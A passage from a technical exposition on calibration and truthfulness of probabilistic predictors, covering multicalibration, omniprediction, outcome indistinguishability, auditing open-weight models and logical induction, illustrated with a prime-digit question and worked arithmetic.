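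In practice, someone has to estimate b from a limited sample of cases with known outcomes, which rules out latent questions. Each search also depends on earlier corrections, so if the algorithm keeps using the same data, it may start to correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with a technique from data privacy. The algorithm submits its current guess for a group's average and gets a slightly noisy answer only if the guess is far off, so it learns little about the sample itself.

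### Correcting the constant report of 1/4

On the same-digit question, the constant report of 1/4 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 3/16. Let c be +1 when N ends in 1 or 9 and −1 when it ends in 3 or 7, each of which happens half the time. When c is +1, the primes' last digits match half the time, so y − f averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. When c is −1, they never match, so y − f is −1/4 and c(y − f) is 1/4. Since c(y − f) averages 1/4 in both cases, the correlation b is 1/4.

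The correction raises the report to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when N ends in 1 or 9 and lowers it to 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 otherwise. The Brier score falls by 1/16, to 1/8. The reduction is exactly b² because c² is always 1 here.

Another correction would require a new auditor whose correlation b with the remaining errors is not zero. No errors remain for N ending in 3 or 7, so the whole correlation comes from N ending in 1 or 9. Anyone with such an auditor could use it to guess whether the primes match for these N. If b is positive and they answer yes with probability (1 + c)/2, they are right with probability 1/2 + 2b. A correlation of only 0.01 would make them right 52% of the time, which the hardness assumption rules out for every feasible auditor.

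The reports of 1/2 and 0 are therefore multicalibrated, to within a negligible tolerance, for every auditor that anyone could run, even though a report of 1/2 is incoherent. A reasoner who factors N and always gives the right answer also passes. Multicalibration is a minimum standard, and one predictor that meets it may still be less informative than another.

### Multicalibration from ordinary training

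Developers usually train a network to minimise its average loss, without running the correction algorithm. Błasiok and colleagues ask whether this training is enough to make the network multicalibrated. Their argument starts from the fact that if f has n nodes and the auditor has k, a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected reports, using the two extra nodes for rounding.

Suppose that f has nearly the lowest squared error possible for n nodes, but an auditor with k nodes has a correlation of b with its errors. Then some network with k + 2 more nodes has an error at least b² lower. This is possible only if the extra nodes substantially improve the best achievable error. That can't happen at many sizes, because the best error never increases with size and always lies between 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for any α, an improvement of more than α occurs for at most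 (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, if a network's squared error is within ε of the best possible for that size, it is multicalibrated for auditors with k nodes, with tolerance

$$
\gamma=\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}.
$$

For auditors with 1,000 nodes and a tolerance of 0.01, there may be about ten million exceptional sizes even if training is perfect. Błasiok and colleagues couldn't show whether this bound is the best possible for neural networks, but they proved that it is, up to a constant factor, for simpler predictors that can read only a limited number of their inputs. For example, the outcome might be the majority result of many coin tosses, of which the predictor can read all but k. The majority of the k unread tosses is still correlated with the outcome, so the best such predictor isn't even multiaccurate. Błasiok and colleagues also show that developers can avoid exceptional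 sizes by adding a small penalty for each node and letting training choose the size.

The theorem extends to other proper losses, including the log loss used to train language models. Most of these models are trained on each text only once, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the result may apply to them if training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. But the outcome they are trained to predict is the next piece of text, so even the network that answers differently in two authors' styles can be perfectly multicalibrated.

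The assumption of near-optimal loss is also very strong. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to assuming unlimited data and computing power, and that they prove nothing about the training methods people use. They warn against concluding that training produces multicalibration automatically. On the same-digit question, a large enough network could factor N, so the best possible error for its size is 0. A trained network of that size that reports 1/2 or 0 has an error of 1/8. Its reports pass every feasible auditor, but setting ε to 1/8 gives a tolerance of at least 0.35, which guarantees almost nothing.

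Near-optimal loss is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the proof only requires that no correction by a small auditor would reduce the loss by much. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a related result for predictions over many possible answers: if no adjustment in a given family would reduce a model's loss by much, the model is close to calibrated in a corresponding sense.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) turns the weaker condition into a practical method. The method fits small decision trees that adjust a trained predictor's reports. Each tree splits cases by whether the report exceeds some value and whether the case belongs to some group. Sums of such trees can make a separate adjustment for each group at each reported value. If repeating the whole fit would lower the squared error by at most ε,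 the multicalibration error is at most √ε, plus an allowance for rounding the reports. For example, if ε is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01 plus that allowance.

Researchers can test this condition, unlike optimal loss, by running the fit again. It held on every dataset tested, including census records, photographs of faces and skin lesions, and online comments. Ordinary training alone often left the predictors poorly multicalibrated, so the theorem about large networks shouldn't replace a check of the particular model. The tests covered only explicit lists of groups, with about 50 groups for the census data.

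### One predictor for many decisions

People use the same probability to make different decisions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who may have an infectious disease. A risk that is acceptable for a walk outside is too high for a shift in a nursing home. Each decision has its own loss function ℓ(y, t), which measures how bad action t is when the outcome is y. People usually train a separate model for each loss, because the best simple model for one may be poor for another.

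Anyone who knew the true probability p wouldn't need separate models. They would choose the action with the lowest expected loss,

$$
k_\ell(p)=\arg\min_t\ \big[\,p\,\ell(1,t)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,t)\,\big].
$$

An *omnipredictor* is a predictor whose reports can stand in for the true probabilities in this calculation. For every loss in some family, the resulting actions do nearly as well as the best rule in a comparison class C:

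$$
\mathbb E[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\le\min_{c\in C}\mathbb E[\ell(y,c(x))]+\delta.
$$

Here the functions c are rival decision rules, and c(x) is an action. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if a predictor is multicalibrated for C with tolerance α, it is an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB for every loss that is convex in the action and changes by at most B per unit of action. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, a user of the reports does at most 0.02 worse than the best rule in C, whichever of these losses they have. Whoever trains the predictor doesn't need to know the loss.

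To see why, take all the cases with report v, and a rival rule whose action may vary among them. Suppose we knew the outcomes and replaced the rule's action in each yes case with its average action over the yes cases, and did the same for the no cases. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the rule's average loss. But multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, since otherwise the rule's actions would be correlated with the outcome among cases with the same report. The rival rule therefore does hardly any better than a rule that takes one fixed action in all these cases. A fraction v of them turn out yes, so the best fixed action is k_ℓ(v), the action a user of the report would choose.

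For example, suppose people can buy a ticket that pays 1 if N's primes match. Each price is a different decision problem. The table shows the average profit per N for someone who buys whenever the report is higher than the price.

| Ticket price | Report is always 1/4 | Report is 1/2 or 0, from the last digit | Report is the right answer, from factoring N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
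| 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The constant report is calibrated, but at prices of 0.10 and 0.30, acting on it earns less than following the simple rule "buy if N ends in 1 or 9". If the hardness assumption holds, acting on the reports based on the last digit does at least as well as any feasible rule at every price, and only someone who can factor N does better.

This is a good reason to use multicalibration as a standard for reports. An honest expert's credence is valuable largely because other people can act on it, even if the expert doesn't know what decisions they face. Multicalibrated reports offer a similar benefit without any assumption about what the reporter believes. The result also makes the choice between proper scoring rules matter less, because a single omnipredictor can nearly match both the best Brier score and the best log score in the comparison class.

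The guarantee applies to average losses over the same population of cases, so it can fail if the population changes or if the report influences the outcome. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also fail for losses that aren't convex, and for rules that apply a threshold to a function in C. It covers the rule "operate if the risk score is above 5" only if C contains that rule, not just the risk score.

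### The cost in data

A predictor can be calibrated to within error ε by estimating the overall rate of yes outcomes and always reporting it. This takes about 1/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Multicalibration takes more. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ samples, or a million for the same error, are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. The original 2017 algorithm is guaranteed to work with about 1/ε⁷ samples, or 100 trillion.

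The number of groups matters surprisingly little. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an algorithm for which the number of samples grows roughly as

$$
\frac{1/\varepsilon+\ln|C|}{\varepsilon^2}.
$$

For an error of 0.01, the first term in the numerator is 100, and a million groups add only about 14 to it.

Omniprediction alone is cheaper, at about 1/ε² samples times a factor for the complexity of the losses and rival rules. The reason is easiest to see in a short proof from *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023). Imagine replacing the real outcomes with *modelled* outcomes, drawn at random with the predictor's own probabilities. In this imaginary world the reports are the true probabilities, so no rival can do better than a user who acts on them. It remains to show that neither the user's loss nor the rival's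 changes much when the real outcomes return. For the user, calibration is enough. For a rival rule c, the change in average loss is

$$
\mathbb E\big[(y-f(x))\,\big(\ell(1,c(x))-\ell(0,c(x))\big)\big],
$$

and multiaccuracy keeps this small if the second factor is one of the auditors. The proof never uses calibration within each group, which is what makes multicalibration expensive. Comparing real with modelled outcomes is also the idea behind outcome indistinguishability, and Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that one form of it is equivalent to multicalibration.

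Until Noarov and Roth's result, the algorithms with the best guarantees produced randomised predictors, which can give different reports for identical cases, as can language models that sample their answers. Noarov and Roth show how calibration can hide this inconsistency. Suppose there are two equally common questions, one whose answer is always no and one whose answer is always yes. For the first, a system reports 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it does the reverse. The answer is yes in exactly a third of the cases where it reports 1/3 and two-thirds of the cases where it reports 2/3, so the system is perfectly calibrated. But fixing its report for each question in advance would make it miscalibrated. Noarov and Roth's algorithm produces a predictor that always gives the same report for the same case, without needing significantly more data.

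### The cost in computation

The search for an auditor takes the most computation. Checking every group takes time proportional to the number of groups, which is feasible for a list of 50 topics but not for every property that a small program can compute. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, the search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*. In this problem, some rule in a class agrees with noisy labels noticeably more often than chance, perhaps 70% of the time, and the learner must find any rule that beats chance, perhaps by agreeing 51% of the time. Fast methods exist for some classes, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

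Researchers therefore usually can't confirm that a model is multicalibrated for a rich class of auditors. They can check a list of groups, or train a second model to predict the first one's errors, but failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that none exists. On the same-digit question, searching for an auditor that defeats the report of 1/2 means trying to refute the hardness assumption.

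## Outcome indistinguishability: predictions a bounded observer cannot refute

We can use a predictor's probabilities to generate outcomes. If a system reports a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow, we can write down "rain" with probability 0.7, and doing this for every day of a year gives a simulated weather record. If no observer with limited computing power could tell such a record from the real one, then nothing those observers could see would count against the system's probabilities. Dwork and colleagues formalized this idea as outcome indistinguishability in 2020, borrowing from cryptography, where random-looking bits are good enough if no efficient program can tell them from coin tosses.

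### The definition

As before, x is a case, f(x) is the report, and y is the real outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let ỹ be a *modelled* outcome, which is 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise. A *distinguisher* A is a procedure that takes a case and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor f is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class $\mathcal A$ of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if

$$
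\big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal A.
$$

For any distinguisher A in the class, the probability that A outputs 1 on a random case with its real outcome differs by at most ε from the probability that it outputs 1 on a random case with a modelled outcome. This difference is A's *advantage*. Only the difference matters, so an output of 1 doesn't stand for "real" or "invented".

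For example, one distinguisher tests the constant report of 1/4 on the same-digit question by outputting 1 when N ends in 3 or 7 and the outcome is yes. It never outputs 1 on real outcomes, but on modelled outcomes it does so in a quarter of the cases where N ends in 3 or 7, which is 1/8 of all cases. Its advantage is 0.125, so the constant report fails for any smaller tolerance.

### Why a report of 1/2 passes

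For the reasoner who reports 1/2 when N ends in 1 or 9 and 0 otherwise, the modelled answer is a coin toss whenever N ends in 1 or 9, while the real answer for a given N is fixed. A distinguisher gets only one answer with each N, so it can't see the modelled answer vary. More cases wouldn't expose the coin tosses either, because random numbers of this size practically never repeat.

A little algebra makes this precise. Let c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). This is 1 if A outputs 1 only when the outcome is yes, −1 if it does so only when the outcome is no, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. Since outcomes are 0 or 1, A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + c(x)y. The term A(x, 0) is the same for real and modelled outcomes, and ỹ averages f(x), so

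$$
\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]=\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(y-f(x))\big].
$$

The advantage is therefore the size of a correlation with the predictor's errors.

Running a distinguisher twice on the same N, once with each answer, gives c. If c correlated even slightly with this reasoner's errors, we could beat a coin toss when N ends in 1 or 9, as with the auditors in the previous section. The hardness assumption rules that out, so no feasible distinguisher can refute the report of 1/2.

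Dwork and colleagues observe that if the answer is yes for half the cases and no for the other half, and no efficient observer can tell which half a case belongs to, then reporting 1/2 for every case captures all that is feasible to know. They point out that this reverses the usual arrangement in cryptography, because a random model imitates a deterministic world rather than a deterministic process imitating a random one.

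A distinguisher that could factor N could tell real outcomes from modelled ones by outputting 1 whenever the outcome is the right answer. This is always true of real outcomes and true of modelled ones 3/4 of the time, so its advantage is 1/4, which equals the average distance between the reports and the right answers. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that whenever the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage is the average distance between the reports and the true probabilities. Outcome indistinguishability is therefore equivalent to accuracy when the distinguishers have unlimited computing power.

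The definition compares outcomes and doesn't require the reports themselves to be indistinguishable from the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show that this stronger requirement is usually infeasible. One very simple test takes the real outcome and a probability for it, and outputs 0 with probability equal to the distance between them, and 1 otherwise. On the same-digit question, the true probabilities are the right answers, so the test always outputs 1 when given them, but only 3/4 of the time when given reports of 1/2 or 0. Whenever the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, a predictor can pass this test only if it is close to the truth on average.

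### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years under some treatment. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's predictions, and it should not be able to tell which it has. Its ability to tell them apart depends on what it can see of the program.

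At the lowest level, the board sees *outcomes only*. At the next level, it also sees the *predictions*, which are the program's probabilities for each patient in the files. This can make a large difference, as an earlier example shows. The system in that example reports 1 if N ends in 1 or 9 and its hundreds digit is even, and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher that can use only N's last digit and the outcome can't refute it. One that also sees the report can output 1 when the report is 1 and the outcome is no, which happens in 1/8 of real cases and never with modelled outcomes.

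A board with *queries* can ask for the program's probability for any patient, including an invented one, such as the patient in the file but ten years older. Queries add power only if the board chooses them after seeing the file. Suppose it makes all its queries in advance, then loses access to the program and keeps only t bits of notes. There are 2ᵗ sets of notes, and for each we can write an ordinary distinguisher with those notes built in. A predictor that passes all these distinguishers also passes the board.

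Finally, the board may have the *code*, and can then study how the program works as well as what it outputs.

A board with many files isn't much stronger than the definition's distinguisher, which gets one case at a time. If we replace the real outcomes in m files with modelled ones, one file at a time, the total change in the board's behaviour is the sum of m small changes, each of which is the advantage of a distinguisher that looks at a single file. For a board with queries, a tolerance of 0.0001 on single files therefore guarantees a tolerance of 0.01 on 100 files.

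### Equivalence with multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy when distinguishers receive outcomes but not predictions, and to multicalibration when they receive both. One direction follows from the formula for the advantage. The function c takes values between −1 and 1, so it is an auditor in the sense of the previous section. If f is multiaccurate with tolerance ε for all the auditors that come from distinguishers in $\mathcal A$, then no distinguisher in $\mathcal A$ has an advantage above ε. If A also receives the prediction, then c depends on the prediction, and the same argument uses multicalibration instead. Computing c takes only two runs of A, so an auditor takes little computation if its distinguisher does.

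Conversely, for any group S, let A output 1 if the case is in S and the outcome is yes. A's advantage is the gap between the average report in S and the fraction of yes outcomes there, multiplied by the share of all cases that fall in S. Limiting the gap in a small group therefore requires a small tolerance. For calibration to within 0.05 inside every group with at least 1% of the cases, the proof by Dwork and colleagues requires a tolerance of about 0.000001, even if the system rounds its reports to 20 values.

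### The size of a predictor that passes

Dwork and colleagues prove that for every level, some predictor passes, and that its size doesn't depend on how complicated the truth is. They measure size by the number of logic gates in a circuit. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers, q is the number of queries each can make, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and O(·) hides constant factors.

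| The distinguisher sees | Equivalent condition | Size that is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| outcomes only | multiaccuracy | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| predictions | multicalibration | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| answers to queries | none known | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| code | none known | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

The proofs use the correction algorithm from the previous section, with smaller steps. The algorithm starts from reports of 1/2 and makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, where ε is the tolerance. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 33.

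When distinguishers receive only outcomes or predictions, each correction adds two copies of one distinguisher and some arithmetic, at most $3s$ gates in all. After 33 corrections, the predictor has about $100s$ gates. When distinguishers can query the predictor, each copy of a distinguisher must contain copies of the current predictor, so each correction multiplies the predictor's size by about $2q + 1$, where $q$ is the number of queries. For ten queries and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on its size is around $10^{44}s$ gates.

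The bound on the predictor's size is even larger when distinguishers can read its code, because the bound allows for distinguishers whose running time is any fixed power of the program's length. Each correction can then raise the predictor's size to a fixed power. But if the distinguishers' running time grows only like the square root of the program's length, a size of O(s/ε⁴) is enough. Access to code therefore requires a much larger predictor only if the distinguishers have time to analyse most of the code.

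### Cheap tests that no efficient predictor passes

Dwork and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no method could improve much in general on the enormous bound for queries. The assumption concerns *k-cliques*, sets of k points in a network, every two of which are linked. Known methods for counting the k-cliques among n points take a number of steps that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, and the assumption is that no method avoids this growth.

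Counting k-cliques is hard, but it becomes easy with help on smaller cliques. Each k-clique containing a point v consists of v and a (k − 1)-clique among v's neighbours. If we add up the (k − 1)-cliques among the neighbours of every point, we count each k-clique k times, so

$$
\#\{k\text{-cliques}\}=\frac1k\sum_v \#\{(k-1)\text{-cliques among the neighbours of } v\}.
$$

In a network of four points with all six links present, each point has three neighbours with three links between them. The number of triangles is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 4.

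Suppose each case is a network paired with a yes-or-no question about how many cliques of a given size it contains, for sizes from very small up to k. One distinguisher computes the right answer for the smallest size and outputs 1 if the outcome agrees. Real outcomes always agree, so a predictor has to be right almost every time on these questions to pass. The next distinguisher handles cliques one point larger. It queries the predictor about the smaller cliques, uses the formula to combine the answers, and checks the outcome against the result. The predictor now has to be right about this size too, and the argument continues up to size k.

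Each distinguisher needs only about n³ steps and n queries, whatever k is, but a predictor that passes them all needs nearly as much computation as counting k-cliques. To allow for a predictor that is occasionally wrong, the distinguishers spread each query over several randomised networks and combine the answers. The required tolerance is 1/(100k), or 0.001 for cliques of ten points.

Some of the support for the clique assumption came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The refutation doesn't directly give a faster way to count cliques. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof that much faster clique counting would refute a version of the hypothesis about counting solutions. This version assumes less than the original, which is about deciding whether a solution exists. It could still be true, but there is now less reason to be confident in it.

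Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound from a much safer assumption, that no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory. If it holds, there are efficient query tests that no efficient predictor passes. However, this result requires that the tolerance shrinks as the cases get larger and that nobody can compute the real outcomes efficiently.

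### Auditing a model with open weights

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query programs that estimate risk, such as those many American courts use, because records of past predictions allow only weaker tests. Publishing a language model's weights gives everyone query access, and the code as well. Showing that such a model is multicalibrated doesn't show that it will pass the tests users can run by querying it.

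If a model fails a test that uses only predictions, a predictor not much larger could pass that test and all others that take similar amounts of computation. A model that fails a test that uses queries has also made wrong reports, but the lower bounds mean there may be no predictor that passes every such test and is feasible to compute. A rule that bans any model that fails a query test could therefore ban every feasible model.

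The amount of computation an auditor needs also depends on the form of access. In the theorems, a query counts as a single step, however large the model is. An auditor who has only the weights must run the model to answer each query, which takes as much computation as producing a report.

### Distinguishers larger than the predictor

The predictors given by the O(s/ε²) bound are larger than the distinguishers they withstand. A small predictor that could withstand much larger distinguishers would be more reassuring, since a critic may have at least as much computing power as the model. For a predictor size fixed in advance, this is impossible in general, because some yes-or-no problem is always slightly too complex for predictors of that size but solvable by a slightly larger distinguisher.

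Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, avoid this by fixing the problem first and choosing the size afterwards. They show that for every yes-or-no problem, there is a size $s$ and a predictor of that size that no distinguisher of size up to $s^{100}$ can refute, with a tolerance of 0.1. They start with a small predictor. If a distinguisher of size up to $s^{100}$ refutes it, they correct the predictor, which makes it larger, and repeat the test with $s$ set to the new size. The number of corrections is limited, so at some size no distinguisher succeeds. The theorem about code in the 2020 paper already implied this result, but nobody had pursued the consequences.

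For cases described by $n$ bits, the size $s$ may be as large as $n^{10^{300}}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing practical. The same-digit question is a much better example. Reading N's last digit takes almost no computation and, if the hardness assumption holds, no feasible distinguisher can refute the resulting reports, however much more computation it uses.

Other recent work is closer to practice. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a statistical test that needs only a classifier's outputs. The test trains a distinguisher on data the classifier hasn't seen and checks whether the distinguisher can tell real labels from modelled ones. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for making predictions as outcomes arrive, where the outcomes can be yes or no, numbers, or lists of numbers.

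### Consistency checks as distinguishers

The coherence tests on language models compared a model's reports with one another, while a distinguisher compares them with outcomes. But if a predictor passes the right outcome tests, its predictions must also be nearly consistent with one another.

Take a claim with report p and outcome y, and its negation with report p′ and outcome 1 − y. Let an auditor see both reports and use the weight σ, the sign of 1 − p − p′. It is +1 if the reports sum to less than 1, −1 if they sum to more, and 0 if they sum to exactly 1. Suppose that the correlation of σ with the errors is at most ε on each question:

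$$
\mathbb E[\sigma\,(y-p)]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E[\sigma\,((1-y)-p')]\le\varepsilon.
$$

When we add these, y cancels, and

$$
\mathbb E\,|1-p-p'|=\mathbb E[\sigma\,(1-p-p')]\le 2\varepsilon.
$$

The average violation of the negation rule is therefore at most 2ε.

Suppose a model always gives 0.80 to "this pump will fail within 30 days" and 0.35 to "it will not". These add up to 1.15, which is more than 1, so σ is −1. If a fraction w of the pumps fail, the two correlations are 0.80 − w and w − 0.65. They add up to 0.15 for every w, so at least one of them is 0.075 or more. We therefore know that the model fails an outcome test without seeing any outcomes, which is why consistency checks also work on latent questions.

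The corresponding distinguisher outputs 1 on a yes outcome if the two reports sum to less than 1, and on a no outcome if they sum to more. It needs queries because it has to ask for the report on the negation after seeing the claim. The general bound for queries is discouraging, but repairing this fault takes only two runs of the model. We replace the report p on the claim with (p + 1 − p′)/2, where p′ is the report on the negation, and do the same for p′. This turns 0.80 and 0.35 into 0.725 and 0.275. It also reduces the sum of the two squared errors by half the square of the violation, whatever the outcome.

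By the same argument, if exactly one of k labels applies, the sum of their reports differs from 1 by at most kε on average. This kind of auditor would catch Jev, whose reports for three labels were 0.047 too high on average. The argument also covers the rule that at most two of the three claims about coins can be true, with an auditor that acts only when the reports sum to more than 2.

The law of total probability takes more work because it multiplies reports together. Let a be the report on X, $w_z$ the report that an unknown fact is in state z, and $b_z$ the report on X given z. Let $t_z$ be 1 if z is the actual state and 0 otherwise. Then

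$$
a-\sum_z b_z w_z=\sum_z\Big[t_z\,(y-b_z)+b_z\,(t_z-w_z)\Big]-(y-a).
$$

The right-hand side contains only errors on the separate questions, some weighted by $b_z$. We count the error on "X given z" only when z turns out to be true. If an auditor given the sign of the left-hand side has correlation at most ε with each of these terms, the average gap is at most (2k + 1)ε for k states. In the textile plant example, the Gazette is either careful or careless, so k = 2 and the bound is 5ε.

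Outcome indistinguishability enforces a coherence rule only if some auditor in the class can apply it. For N ending in 1, "the primes match" and "5 is a square modulo N" are equivalent. An auditor can compare the model's two reports with almost no computation, so a model that gives the statements probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 fails this test. It would fail even if nobody had discovered quadratic reciprocity, because the class of all small circuits would still include the test.

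The report of 1/2 breaks a rule that takes much more computation to check, which is that a coherent report must equal the right answer, y. The report misses by y − 1/2, and the sign of that difference answers the same-digit question. Any auditor that could compute the sign could solve the problem, so no feasible auditor can enforce this rule and the incoherent report passes. If the general coherence problem is as hard as most researchers believe, a feasible class of auditors also cannot check every logical connection among a long list of claims.

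A system could avoid inconsistencies within a short list of claims by predicting all the answers jointly, with one probability for each possible combination. The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of claims. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a size bound for such predictors that includes a term of roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{2^\ell+1}$ for ℓ claims, where ε is the tolerance. When ε is 0.1, this term is about a thousand for one claim and a billion for three.

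### Truthful as unrefuted

These results suggest defining a truthful report as one that no test in a specified class can refute, which a system without beliefs could satisfy. Strictly, the definition applies to a predictor over a population of cases, because one outcome can't refute a single reported probability of 0.7.

The definition refers to cases, reports and outcomes, but not to a belief or a credence p that exists before the report. Two systems with the same outputs pass the same tests that use only outcomes, predictions and queries, even if they work differently inside. A distinguisher with access to the code can also inspect a system's internals, but it uses them only to tell real outcomes from modelled ones. We also no longer have to decide whether a model's written probability, its token probability or a probe's output is its real credence, because we can test each as a separate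 predictor.

The scoring approach couldn't determine whether an honest report on the same-digit question should match the right answer or a credence of 1/2. Under the new definition, 1/2 is truthful relative to every feasible test when N ends in 1 or 9, but untruthful relative to a test that factors N. Someone who sincerely reports 1/4 for every N is honest but not truthful, because a test that checks the last digit refutes the report. A system that secretly factored N and still reported 1/2 would count as truthful, so this definition of truthfulness doesn't replace honesty.

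Whether a report counts as truthful depends on the class of distinguishers, so anyone who calls a report truthful should say which tests they mean, what information the tests can use, and which cases they cover. Dwork and colleagues consider what happens when someone adds information to the description of each case, such as a new measurement for every patient. Distinguishers that use this information may refute a predictor that passed before, so a report can stop being truthful. We can then resume correcting the existing predictor. Each correction brings it closer to the truth, so only a limited number of significant revisions are possible.

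Choosing the class of distinguishers also lets people decide which mistakes matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has to detect obstructions. Its detector could have an average error of 1% and still miss most parked vehicles, if those are rare. Distinguishers that look for large obstructions would expose this failure. Hu and colleagues argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 can be better than one with an average error of 0.1, if the largest advantage of any distinguisher is 0.01 against the first and 0.1 against the second.

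The class of distinguishers can be large without requiring an impractical amount of data. By a standard statistical bound, about 350,000 random cases with known outcomes are enough to measure the advantages of a million fixed distinguishers to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. Latent questions have no cases with known outcomes, so the only tests anyone can run directly are those in which the outcome cancels out.

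## Probabilities for mathematical facts that are too costly to compute

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, completed a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anyone who had earlier given the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 was therefore not logically omniscient, but that did not make them dishonest.

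In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified a proof of the hypothesis as correct. The hypothesis therefore follows from the axioms, as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and a coherent agent would have had to be equally sure of both in 1859, when Riemann proposed it. Mathematicians instead raise and lower their confidence in a conjecture as partial results come in, and some do this better than others. There are several theories of what doing it well means for a reasoner with limited computing power.

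### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) adapts the Dutch book argument by limiting who can bet against the reasoner. In the original argument, a bookie who happens to know the right answer can exploit a credence of 1/2 on the same-digit question. Under the new criterion, a reasoner is exploitable only if some efficient program can keep finding profitable bets.

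An imagined reasoner publishes prices for mathematical sentences every day. A ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A slow but reliable process lists theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A *trader* is a program that decides what to buy and sell at each day's prices, and its running time on day n can grow only polynomially with n.

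We value a trader's tickets under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far. The trader *exploits* the prices if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5, and from then on it gains 0.50 a day, so its total profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. If arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30 cost 5 in total and are together worth at least 10.

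### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and let one more of them into the market each day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. Merge all the copies into a single firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
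4. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's orders can gain at most $2^{-n}$, whichever sentences are true.

With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than 2. If some trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would have unlimited possible gains, and so would the firm. But step 4 keeps the firm's total gain below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so no trader can exploit the prices.

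Step 4 looks circular because the firm's orders depend on the prices. The definition makes it possible by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of any ticket the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of any ticket it wants to sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches by brute force for prices close enough to these.

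Continuity also handles sentences about their own price. Take the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.80". If the price is below 0.80, the sentence is true and the ticket is underpriced, but at 0.80 or above the sentence is false and the ticket is worthless. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 0.80, eventually getting so close that no trader can reliably predict whether it will be below 0.80.

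### What the prices eventually do

If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy below 0.40 and sell above 0.60, gaining at least 0.20 each time. So the price of every sentence converges to a limit. These limits are coherent. For instance, if the limiting prices of two mutually exclusive claims didn't add up to the limiting price of "one or the other", a trader could profit every day by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one.

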